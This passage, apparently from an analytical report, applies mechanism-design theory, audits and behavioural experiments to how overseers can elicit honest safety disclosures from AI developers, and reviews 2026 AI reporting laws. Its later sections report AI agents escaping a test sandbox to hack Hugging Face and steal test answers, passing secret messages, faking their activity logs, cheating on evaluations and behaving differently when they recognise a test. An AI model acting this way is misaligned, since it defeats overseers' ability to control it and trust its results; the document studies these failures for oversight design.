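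This argument requires that agents can show all their evidence at once and that their types are independent. Their preferences must also have what Ben-Porath and colleagues call *simple type dependence*, meaning that all types of an agent judge outcomes on the same scale, although some types may prefer higher positions and others lower ones. The principal must care about each agent's position on that scale, with a weight that depends on the agent's type.

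The certificate scheme satisfies these conditions because it has only two possible decisions and no payments. A scheme that pays for admissions does not, because developers differ in how much money would make up for a restriction. If one wants 10 and another wants 4, no single scale fits both. Similarly, in Hancart's example of an incriminating document, both types rank the three possible treatments in the same order but differ in how strongly they prefer one to another, and the principal gains from commitment. An overseer therefore doesn't need commitment when it only reads documents and decides, but does when it offers to pay.

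The same theory covers a principal who can give one thing to one of several agents. Suppose an overseer can admit one of two developers to a pilot programme and wants the one with the higher safety score. The first developer has proof of its score with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.9, so their cutoffs are 41 and 24. Ben-Porath and colleagues' result implies that the overseer should favour the first, because its silence is weaker evidence of a low score. The first developer gets the place unless the second proves a score above 41, in which case the higher proven score wins.

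### Evidence that the developer has to go and get

Certificates don't come with a model. The developer has to run tests or commission them, it may be able to choose among several tests, and it may not know how they will turn out. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2026), in *Mechanism design for acquisition of/stochastic evidence*, show that the best procedure may then need seven steps:

1. The developer reports its type.
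2. The overseer recommends a way to look for evidence.
3. The developer looks.
4. It reports what it has found.
5. The overseer asks for a particular item.
6. The developer shows an item.
7. The overseer decides.

They give examples where each of these steps is necessary, and the overseer's requests may have to be random. If the developer can always show everything it has found, the overseer can expect the complete results, and the fourth and fifth steps are unnecessary.

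The procedure shrinks further, to a single round, if each type has one test that is more informative than its others. "More informative" means that the overseer could reproduce the results of any other test by adding noise to the results of this one, and that the added noise would not give any type a new way to cheat. The developer reports its type and takes its most informative test, and the overseer decides based on the report and the result.

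Ben-Porath and colleagues illustrate this with an employee's productivity, but a safety score works equally well. Suppose a model's true score is equally likely to be 90 or 60, and the developer can choose any test whose result equals the true score on average. The overseer decides whether to license the model, and if it does, it gains the true score minus some threshold. If the true score is 60, the developer can choose an erratic test that gives 90 two times in three and 0 otherwise. If the overseer licenses every model that shows a 90, six in ten of the licensed models have a true score of 90, and the average true score among them is 78. Licensing them is the best the overseer can do if its threshold is below 78. If the threshold is higher, it should license nobody.

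In this example, too, a promise wouldn't help the overseer. A December 2023 draft of the same paper contains a general result that the published version leaves out. A principal gains nothing from commitment if, under some optimal mechanism, he is indifferent among all the agent's best replies. With random evidence, this requires stronger assumptions about the principal's preferences than in the 2019 paper, but those assumptions add no restriction when there are only two decisions, such as accept or reject.

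The result has limits even for two decisions. Preusser studies a principal who decides on a proposal when the agent has to acquire the relevant information, and finds that the principal can do strictly better with commitment. The best rule sometimes rejects a proposal the principal would rather accept, and sometimes accepts one he would rather reject. Such a rule can presumably give the agent a reason to do the research, but once the research is done, the principal would prefer to break the rule.

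An overseer may also care about when evidence arrives. A developer that discovers a costly safeguard might keep quiet because the overseer would require it to use the safeguard. Curello and Sinander study an agent who privately observes a breakthrough, can prove it at any later time, and would be worse off if the principal used it purely in her own interest. They show that a good mechanism keeps the agent indifferent between immediate and delayed disclosure. In an important special case, the principal treats the agent generously until a deadline, then harshly if the agent still hasn't disclosed a breakthrough. In general, the treatment may worsen gradually. The principal has to commit to the schedule in either case, because the harsh phase is inefficient for both sides.

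### Inspections

An overseer that can test models itself doesn't have to rely on what developers choose to show. Townsend (1979) introduced models of *costly verification*, in which the principal can pay to check an agent's report.

Suppose the overseer restricts every model that its developer reports as dangerous, without compensation. The developer of a dangerous model could gain 10 by reporting "safe". To deter this, the overseer audits one in five "safe" reports with a perfect test and imposes a fine of 50 for lying. The expected fine for a lie is 0.2 × 50 = 10, which cancels the gain. The overseer doesn't audit reports of danger, because no developer gains by falsely reporting danger. Since every developer reports honestly, the overseer audits only safe models, 14 of every 100 models overall, and never collects a fine.

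Erlanson and Kleiner (2020), in *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions*, reach similar conclusions for a principal who can check several agents' claims but can't use money. He loses nothing by using only direct mechanisms in which agents report truthfully, even if he could talk to the agents and check them over many rounds. He may as well threaten the harshest penalty, because nobody lies and so he never imposes it. He also needs to check only the claims that change his decision.

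In their best mechanism, each agent can either vote for or against a proposal or make a specific claim that counts for more. The principal subtracts the cost of checking each claim from the claimed value. Suppose a developer claims that releasing its model would bring a benefit of 8. Checking that claim would cost 2, so it counts as 6. An outside tester claims a harm of 5, which would cost 1 to check, so that claim counts as 4. The overseer approves the release because 6 exceeds 4. If a bare vote from the developer would have counted as only 3, the overseer would have rejected the release without the developer's claim, so it checks that claim. It does not need to check the tester's.

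### Capped fines, inaccurate audits and broken promises

With a fine F and no other penalty, the overseer has to audit a share 10/F of "safe" reports. A cap of 20 on fines means auditing half of them, and with a cap below 10 even universal audits don't deter the lie. The overseer is better off if the audit takes place before release, because it can then restrict the model as well as fine the developer. A liar gains 10 only if it escapes the audit, so the necessary share falls to

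$$a=\frac{10}{10+F}.$$

The audit probability needed to deter the lie is one in six for a fine of 50 and one in two for a fine of 10. An overseer that can't impose a fine can still deter the lie by auditing everyone before release.

Inaccurate audits catch fewer liars and punish some honest developers. Suppose the test is right eight times in ten for both kinds of model, and the only penalty is a fine of 50. The overseer now has to audit one "safe" report in four, since 0.25 × 0.8 × 50 = 10. An honest developer with a safe model expects to pay 0.25 × 0.2 × 50 = 2.5 in undeserved fines, but it still reports "safe" because a restriction would cost it 4.

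If the test is right with probability q, the expected undeserved fine is 10(1 − q)/q, which exceeds 4 when q is below 5/7. This is the same threshold at which the overseer needed fines to obtain admissions. Below it, developers of safe models would rather accept the restriction than risk an audit, unless the overseer also rewards those that pass.

Banerjee and Chen point out that if a lie is detected only one time in ten, deterring it may require a penalty ten times as large as the gain. For a lie worth 10, that is a fine of 100, which could bankrupt a small developer. Their mechanism avoids such penalties by asking a second party to forecast whether evidence will refute the claim, but it requires that second party to know the truth.

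Audits also depend on the overseer's commitment to carry them out, whereas reading certificates does not. If every developer reports honestly, each audit wastes money, so the overseer is tempted to skip it. Developers that expect the overseer to skip audits will lie. Erlanson and Kleiner note that Ben-Porath and colleagues' result about commitment does not carry over to costly verification, although the two kinds of model are close enough that one can be used to compute optimal mechanisms for the other.

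Suppose an audit costs 1, the overseer can restrict a model that fails it, and stopping a dangerous model that would otherwise have gone undetected is worth 20 to the overseer, not counting the fine. If the overseer can't commit to audits in advance, it is willing to audit only if at least 5 per cent of "safe" reports are false. In equilibrium, about one in eight developers of dangerous models lies, and the overseer audits one "safe" report in six, so most of the liars escape. A law that fixed the number of audits in advance would remove the problem if it were enforced.

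### Buying or checking

An overseer that has to pay for restrictions can also use audits, but it has to audit admissions of danger rather than claims of safety. If it pays 10 for each admission, the developer of a safe model can gain 6 by falsely reporting danger. With a perfect test and a fine of 50, the overseer has to audit 12 per cent of admissions to cancel that gain. The table compares this scheme with others for the unfavourable case.

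| Scheme | Powers needed | Overseer's average payment | Audits per 100 models | Safe models restricted per 100 | Developers' average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay 10 for any restriction | None | 10 | 0 | 70 | 4.2 |
| Pay 10 for each admission and audit 12% of them | Fine | 3 | 3.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Restrict every model without a certificate | Restrict | 0 | 0 | 7 | −3.28 |
| Restrict on admission and audit 20% of "safe" reports | Restrict and fine | 0 | 14 | 0 | −3 |

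If an audit costs 5, the overseer spends 3.18 on average when it pays for admissions and 0.70 when it restricts without payment. Paying is cheaper only if an audit costs more than about 29. The overseer's spending therefore depends more on its legal powers than on the price of an audit, unless audits are very expensive.

These figures assume that developers already know whether their models are dangerous. If a developer has to spend 1 to find out, the scheme with unpaid restrictions gives it a reason to stay ignorant. Testing loses it an average of 4 (1 on the test and 3 from restrictions), while reporting "safe" without testing carries an expected fine of only 0.3 × 0.2 × 50 = 3. To make the test worthwhile, the overseer has to audit about 27 per cent of "safe" reports instead of 20, which raises the expected fine for an untested report to 4.

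An overseer that pays for admissions has the same problem, because an untested developer can say "safe" and lose nothing. The overseer has to raise its payment from 10 to 13.33, which raises its average payment from 3 to 4. It also has to audit about 22 per cent of admissions to keep untested developers from making them just for the money.

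## Experiments with people and firms

The theorems assume that a developer works out which report pays it best and makes that one. In laboratory experiments, many people don't do this, even when the experimenter has told them that honesty gives them the best chance.

### What people do with a payment rule

In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested the *binarized scoring rule*, which addresses risk aversion by rewarding reports with chances of winning a fixed prize.

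The experimenters picked a red or a blue urn at random and told each participant the probability of red, for example 0.8. The participant then had to report that probability, so the honest answer required no calculation. A participant who reported q won $8 with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the urn was red and 1 − q² if it was blue. The table shows the participant's options when the probability of red is 0.8.

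| Reported probability of red | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

All the participants were undergraduates, and they were told that the most accurate guess gave the best chance of winning. One group also saw the exact chances of winning for every report they considered. In that group, 41.5 per cent of reports differed from the probability the participants had just read, compared with 21.7 per cent in a group that didn't see the chances. Each group had 60 members and played ten rounds.

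When the true probability was not one half, the gap was wider, at 52.8 per cent against 20.3. The false reports in the informed group were off by 17 percentage points on average, and they erred towards 50 per cent more often than away from it. Another group began without the numbers and learned after each round how their reports had paid. The share of their reports that were false rose from 21.7 per cent in the first two rounds to 34.2 per cent in the last two.

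The participants seem to have been hedging. Someone who reports 0.7 instead of 0.8 gives up 5 points of winning chance if the urn is red and gains 15 if it is blue. On average, this lowers the chance of winning by one percentage point, which is worth 8 cents. One participant who mostly stayed near 50 per cent wrote, "When I felt daring, I would move my guesses a little bit". Measured risk aversion did not predict who pulled their reports towards 50 per cent. A calculator that combined the two chances for participants reduced false reports from 52.8 to 39.8 per cent, so some people had failed to combine them correctly.

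The same pattern appeared on harder questions, where participants also saw balls drawn from the urn and had to revise their estimates. When the evidence pointed moderately towards one colour, 11.6 per cent of the informed group's answers were exactly 50 per cent, compared with 2.9 per cent in the group without the numbers. But when a draw settled the question, 84.5 per cent of all answers were right. An overseer can probably buy a conclusive test result more reliably than an estimate based on inconclusive evidence.

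Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa, in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed the pull towards the centre. Their reanalysis checks the calculations but does not test whether other people would behave the same way. A second experiment by Danz and colleagues, with new participants and the ordinary quadratic rule, is better evidence on that point. People who knew how the rule paid again made more false reports. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* describes work by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, who compared rules of this kind with simple unpaid questions online and found that the rules did not always produce better data.

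The problem may extend well beyond forecasts. In *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson review many experiments on whether mechanisms meant to make honesty the best choice do so in practice. They note that auctions, matching algorithms and voting systems all depend on this.

### Would a company do better than a student?

A company is less likely than the students to miscalculate, because it can hire people to do the arithmetic and has more than $8 at stake. But the incentive would still be weak. Under the binarized rule, someone who believes x and reports r lowers their chance of the prize by (x − r)². Suppose the prize is $10 million and a developer believes its model is dangerous with probability 0.8. If it reports 0.6, it gives up 4 percentage points of winning chance, worth $0.4 million. The students had no reason to care which urn it was, but a developer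 cares what the overseer believes and would give up $0.4 million to avoid a restriction that costs it $10 million.

In the laboratory, the most accurate reports came from the group that knew least about the payments, and only one of its 60 members asked for the details. An overseer can't keep a company equally uninformed, since its lawyers will read the payment rule before the company agrees to it.

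Asking for less precision may work better. Danz and colleagues suggest asking which outcome is most likely and paying only if the answer is right. The cheapest bet for a single test already works this way, paying 3.33 for a correct "dangerous" and 1.43 for a correct "safe". A developer whose perfect test has shown danger loses the full 3.33 if it says "safe". Under a quadratic rule, it could report a 0.8 probability of danger and lose only 4 per cent of the maximum payment. The bet also gives a nervous reporter no intermediate answer to choose. An overseer should therefore be wary of the third option in some of Li and Libgober's schemes, which pays something even if the guess is wrong, because people who hedge might choose it too often.

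People who misreport a probability to even out their chances of winning $8 may well turn down large side bets on an inaccurate test, though the urn experiment didn't include such bets.

Precise reports can also mislead an overseer that compares developers. Danz and colleagues repeated an experiment in which people add up numbers and then estimate their chance of having come first in a group of four. Among participants who weren't shown the rule's payments, men estimated their chance at 15 percentage points higher than women who performed equally well. Among those who saw the payments, the gap was 4 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Two developers with quite different views of a danger could likewise submit similar numbers.

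### Silence as bad news

Unravelling depends on whether the overseer is suspicious of developers that keep quiet. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested whether people are suspicious enough. In their experiment, a sender with private information could disclose it or withhold it, and a receiver then had to act. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't been shown. How much senders withheld was closely related to what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were correct on average.

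The example of provable safety scores, spread evenly from 0 to 100, gives an idea of what this kind of leniency might cost. Suppose the overseer treats a silent model as halfway between the average of all models, which is 50, and the true average of the silent ones. If s is the score it assigns to silence, developers with scores below s keep quiet and average s/2, so

$$s=\tfrac12\cdot 50+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{s}{2},\qquad s\approx 33.$$

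A third of developers then say nothing. Their models average 17, and the overseer treats them as 33.

Feedback might correct this leniency in a laboratory, where the experimenter can reveal the truth after each round. An overseer learns what a silent developer was hiding only if something goes wrong or someone leaks it, so it may remain too lenient for years. But a safety institute has expert staff and written procedures, which the individual receivers didn't have. It could also replace judgement with a fixed rule, as in the scheme that restricts every model without a certificate. The overseer wouldn't need to be sceptical to follow such a rule, but it would have to apply the rule even to a developer with a plausible excuse.

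### Who chooses and pays the tester

An outside tester could report what a developer does not, but the tester has a conflict of interest if the developer hires it. The same conflict exists in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly report since 1996 from an auditor they choose and pay.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed the arrangement for 233 of 473 plants, which they chose at random, and left it alone for the other 240. The experiment lasted two years and had four parts:

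- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900. The other plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, which was less than most audits would have cost if the auditors had taken all the measurements.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings.
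- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The engineers also checked some plants under the old arrangement, without telling the auditors that they might. The auditors had reported that 93 per cent of those plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, with 73 per cent of those plants between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The engineers found only 19 per cent in that range and 59 per cent over the limit. Across all pollutants, the auditors reported 29 per cent more of the readings as legal than the engineers did.

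Under the new arrangement, that excess shrank by about 80 per cent, from 29 percentage points to 5. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants where a central fund paid them. The improvement therefore didn't come only from better auditors joining the new arrangement. Some false reporting continued under it, with 39 per cent of the auditors' particle readings still falling just inside the limit, against 14 per cent of the engineers'.

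The plants with the new arrangement responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. The worst polluters accounted for most of the reduction, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This fits the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. Honest reports mattered because the regulator acted on them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten.

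The experiment tested the four parts together, so its random assignment can't show which of them had an effect. The evidence on the accuracy bonus alone is weaker. Reported pollution at plants in the scheme had been falling, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. It didn't jump at the other plants. Duflo and colleagues treat this as a sign that the bonus had an effect of its own, but acknowledge that they didn't randomise it and that something else might have changed at the same time.

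The bonus is a small, practical version of a payment tied to a correlated signal. It involved no fines, and the lowest fee was still two thirds of the highest. The theorems usually require far larger differences in payment, but here the auditor had much less to gain from lying than a developer would from hiding a dangerous model. The random assignment had also removed the auditor's main reason to please the plant.

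An overseer copying the scheme would face difficulties that Gujarat's regulator didn't. In Gujarat, the auditors and engineers used the same standard procedures, typically within two weeks of each other. But two honest teams testing an AI model may get different results because one tried harder or had a better method. A bonus for agreement would then discourage the better team from reporting what only it could find. Random assignment also needs enough testers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year of the experiment, but few organisations can test an advanced AI model for dangerous capabilities.

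Better auditors didn't solve the problem of plants failing to report either. Each year, about 30 per cent of the plants in the new scheme submitted no audit, which was not significantly different from the share among the other plants.

### Firms that report their own violations

Under the US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy, a company that discovers its own violation, reports it promptly and corrects it gets a lower penalty. The agency also inspects companies that report nothing, so the policy resembles the scheme that restricts developers who admit that a model is dangerous and audits "safe" reports.

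In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) studied what happened under the Clean Air Act after facilities reported violations and committed to further self-monitoring. On average, these facilities had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators inspected them less. But Toffel and Short found evidence of both effects only among facilities with clean past records. In the published version, Toffel and Short (2011) concluded more generally that companies that disclosed violations went on to improve, so the lighter scrutiny was justified.

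These are correlations, because the companies chose whether to report. A new manager who takes the law seriously might disclose old violations and prevent new ones, and might have prevented them even without lower penalties for reporting. So the results don't show that lower penalties lead companies to commit fewer violations. An overseer that only wants to know which companies to trust can still use the correlation, if it holds once companies realise what they gain by admitting violations.

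How much a self-reported violation reveals about a company depends on the penalty for admitting it. Toffel and Short argue that a signal separates good companies from bad ones only if bad ones can't afford to send it. They consider self-reported violations more informative than most voluntary programmes, which cost companies almost nothing to join. Each reduction in the penalty brings in more reports but also makes reporting easier for bad companies, so each report may be less informative.

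Companies may also use low-penalty admissions to report minor violations instead of serious ones. They have been more likely to use the policy for breaches of reporting requirements than for serious emissions. Suppose a facility is hiding a serious violation that carries a fine of 50, and an inspector would find it with probability 0.2, so the expected fine is 10. If the facility confesses to a paperwork error at a cost of 1 and the regulator then halves its inspections, the expected fine drops to 5 and the facility comes out 4 ahead. Regulators can limit this by reserving lighter scrutiny for companies with good records, as they apparently did here, drawing on years of inspections. An overseer of AI developers has much shorter records, so it might do better to lower the penalty for the reported violation without inspecting less often.

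### Which assumptions the evidence supports

The studies differ in how firmly they establish cause and effect, as well as in the assumption they test.

| Assumption | Study | Type of evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| People understand the payment rule and follow it | Danz and colleagues | Laboratory experiment | Weakened, especially for precise probabilities |
| Observers treat silence as bad news | Jin and colleagues | Laboratory experiment | Weakened where feedback is scarce |
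| Testers report honestly when the tested firm hires them | Duflo and colleagues | Comparison with independent measurements | Contradicted |
| Independent assignment, fixed pay and rechecks make testers more honest | Duflo and colleagues | Randomised field experiment | Supported for the package as a whole |
| Payment for accuracy adds to honesty | Duflo and colleagues | Change over time, not randomised | Tentatively supported |
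| A firm that admits a violation will behave better afterwards | Toffel and Short | Correlation | Supported mainly for firms with clean records |

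## What AI developers disclose in practice

So far, governments have mostly ordered AI developers to report what they know rather than trying to buy it. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as US states with such laws for the most advanced models. The European Union has one too. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. Two members of the House of Representatives have drafted a bill that would stop states from enforcing laws on AI model development for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

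### What the rules require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026 (Goodwin, 2025). It covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer has to publish a framework that describes how it tests for dangerous capabilities and what it does if it finds them. When it releases a new model, it has to publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. It also sends California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any such assessment for models it uses internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Cal OES receives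 these summaries through a confidential portal, described in its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If lives are at imminent risk, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Almost everything the state receives under SB 53 is a claim by the developer, which writes the summaries and doesn't have to hand over the test records behind them. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but it must keep the full version for five years. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

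New York's RAISE Act follows California closely. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) rewrote it and became law on March 27, 2026, according to LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S08828* (2026). The rewritten act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so developers don't have to report to New York yet. They will have 72 hours to report an incident, and they will have to file reports quarterly unless a new office in the Department of Financial Services agrees to another schedule. The office may also write rules that require more information after an incident. To operate an advanced model in the state, a large developer must file a statement of its owners and contacts. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*.

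The EU's AI Act requires companies that supply general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them and to report serious incidents to the European AI Office without undue delay. The safety chapter of a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how companies can meet these requirements. A company that signs it gives the AI Office a report on each model, including its risk analysis and test results, by the time it puts the model on the market. The company also uses outside evaluators, unless it can't find qualified ones or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. The Act also lets the European Commission demand documents and access to the model, so the Commission can obtain hard evidence.

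| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on risk | Published summary with each release, quarterly summary on internal use | The same | Model report under the code |
| Who receives them | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | The public and an office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
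| Claims or evidence | Claims | Claims | Claims and test results, with a power to demand documents and access |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2026 for the Commission's power to fine |

### Fines as negative payments

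None of these regimes pays a developer for disclosing anything, and New York bills large developers for the cost of the office that reads their reports. In the terms of the theorems, the payment for any report is at most zero and at least the negative of the fine.

As with audits, lying is unprofitable if the fine times the chance of being caught is at least the developer's gain from lying, which is 10 (million dollars) in the running example. California's maximum fine F is 1 per violation, so it would cancel only a tenth of the gain even if the state caught every lie. A lie might involve several violations, such as a false summary, an unreported incident and a breach of the developer's own framework, but the state would have to prove ten of them to cancel the whole gain. In New York four would be enough, since the maximum fines would total 1 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 10.

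The European cap grows with the company. With a turnover of €500 million, the most a company can lose is €15 million, so a two-in-three chance of the maximum fine would deter a lie worth €10 million. With a turnover of €10 billion the cap is €300 million, and a chance of one in thirty would do. California's $1 million is 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and a smaller share for every other. (Smaller developers that train advanced models also have to report incidents, but the penalty clauses in both states apply only to large ones.)

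This probably overstates what a developer gains by lying to California. SB 53 doesn't let the Office of Emergency Services restrict a model, so a developer that tells the truth doesn't lose the 10, at least not directly. But the admission is worth less to the public if nobody can act on it. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that if reports stay inside a state agency with little authority, society pays for the reporting and gets few of the benefits.

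Both states can also fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, which gives developers a reason to promise little. The framework must cover ten listed topics, including outside assessment and the risks of internal use, but the laws don't specify how strict it must be on any of them.

### An attack that nobody had to report

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the attack had come from its own agents, running on two of its models, one of them unreleased. According to Arnold and Llerena, OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills, so it had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking and confined the models to an environment without internet access. The agents exploited an unknown software flaw to get online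 and then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, and for two of those the harm must be death or bodily injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think every part of that definition is arguable, and that the increase in catastrophic risk would be the hardest to establish. At a hearing on August 10, an Office of Emergency Services official said the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. New York and Illinois define an incident in the same words.

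The public knows about the attack because the victim and the developer chose to disclose it. If the law had applied, OpenAI would have had to tell the state little more than the date, why the incident qualified, a short description and whether it involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena list what such a report could leave out, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the agents had and how long OpenAI took to notice.

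In a direct mechanism, the developer reports its type, which here is what it knows about its models' capabilities. The incident form covers only whether an event above a very high threshold has occurred, so a larger fine would not make developers reveal their type. A developer whose model broke out without hurting anyone and a developer whose model never tried to can both truthfully report nothing. An overseer can't treat silence as bad news either, because most silent developers may have had no reportable incident. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the California Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

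The quarterly summaries are broader in scope, but a developer has to summarise only the assessments it has made. Arnold and Llerena point out that without minimum requirements for those assessments, a company has an incentive to skip them or do them less rigorously. A developer could therefore avoid the hard tests and truthfully report that it found nothing.

### What developers have volunteered

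Developers have disclosed more than the law required. Anthropic and Meta reported similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement, and none of these incidents triggered California's law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In August, OpenAI said that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical safety threshold because it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. The company paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls, Fortune (2026) reported.

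The Astra announcement appears to combine an unpaid admission of danger with a restriction that the developer imposed on itself. This is weak evidence for the favourable case, in which the developer of a dangerous model loses less from a restriction than the developer of a safe one. It is weak because a developer loses far less by pausing some internal work than by shelving a product, and because we don't hear from developers that reached a similar threshold and said nothing.

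Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites. In one case, on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had given the model the task of inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic told the police on October 7. That was 81 days later, and the police objected that they had heard nothing for months, according to Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026).

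A false tip that injures nobody probably isn't a critical safety incident in any of the three states. Even if it were, the 81-day delay might be legal in California, where the 15-day reporting period starts only when the developer discovers the incident. A developer that monitors its models badly will therefore have fewer incidents to report.

The US Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. With a subpoena, unlike a reporting duty, the government chooses the documents. But it has to know what to ask for, and it can't see much of what matters. Mills reported in November that both companies hold internal models far stronger than their public ones.

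That month OpenAI also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a given use. For an overseer, a safety case would fall somewhere between a claim and hard evidence. The developer can't easily forge a test signed by an outside laboratory, but it writes the argument and chooses which tests to include. The overseer can safely rely on one submission only if the developer hands over all its evidence, including the tests that went badly.

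### How much an outside test can show

The strongest results in the theory depend on a test that the overseer can trust. Neither California's law nor New York's gives an outside tester or a government body the right to examine a model. Large developers must publish how much outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but a developer that used none could apparently comply by saying so. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the idea behind SB 53 as trusting companies to manage and disclose risks while government bodies check their claims, and concludes that California still has to strengthen its means of evaluating models.

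OpenAI invited two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Their report, published in late August, added a lot to what was known about the agents. According to Mission Local's summary, the agents left one another secret messages, about 1,200 of them found the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. They also faked parts of their own activity logs. But OpenAI limited the investigators to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Readers can therefore learn much from the report about how capable the agents were, but little about how carefully OpenAI behaved.

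Neither California nor New York requires anything like the repeat readings that exposed the auditors in Gujarat. An overseer would need at least the developer's results and an outsider's for the same model, obtained with the same access, to estimate a test's accuracy q before the model's dangers become clear. A few investigations on the developer's terms aren't enough to estimate q. Arnold and Llerena suggest that governments pool what they learn. They point to a provision of the EU's AI Act for confidential exchanges with other countries, and to the expertise of the UK's AI Security Institute, which studies what models can do.

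Models also make test results harder to interpret by cheating. Arnold and Llerena recount METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks". One model that was supposed to update a web app instead produced a screenshot of a fake version. Testers who don't notice the cheating will overrate the model at the task, but those who notice and discard the result may underrate it, because some cheating takes considerable skill. For example, the agents that hacked and robbed Hugging Face were trying to cheat on a test of hacking.

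A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave more safely than it would in use. The effect on the overseer's payments is easy to work out if we replace q with two numbers. Let h be the probability that the test flags a dangerous model and f the probability that it flags a safe one. In the unfavourable case, the payment for a confirmed admission is then 10/h instead of 10/q, and it deters false confessions by developers of safe models if

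$$\frac{10f}{h}\le 4,\qquad\text{that is, } h\ge 2.5f.$$

So without fines, the test has to flag dangerous models at least two and a half times as often as safe ones. Now suppose a dangerous model recognises the test with probability g and then passes it, while safe models behave as before. The test flags only h(1 − g) of the dangerous models, and the condition becomes

$$h(1-g)\ge 2.5f.$$

If dangerous models recognise the test half the time (g = 0.5), h has to be at least five times f, and the payment for a confirmed admission doubles to 20/h. The expected cost stays at 3, because the overseer pays twice as much half as often. But this assumes that the overseer knows g. The developer is more likely to know it, since it can watch the model in many more situations. If the overseer assumes that g is zero and offers 10/h, a developer with a dangerous model expects only 10(1 − g) from confessing,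 so it declines to take part.

Test awareness does much less harm if safe models almost never fail the test. When f is close to zero, nearly any positive value of h(1 − g) is enough, although the payments may have to be large. A test that counts only a completed break-in as a failure meets this condition, because a model without the skill can't complete one. Test awareness weakens a clean result more, because a dangerous model that recognised the test would also get one. It is therefore a bigger problem for an overseer that restricts every model without a safety certificate than for one that pays for confirmed admissions, since the certificate scheme assumed that no dangerous model could earn a certificate.

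### Developers that don't know their own type

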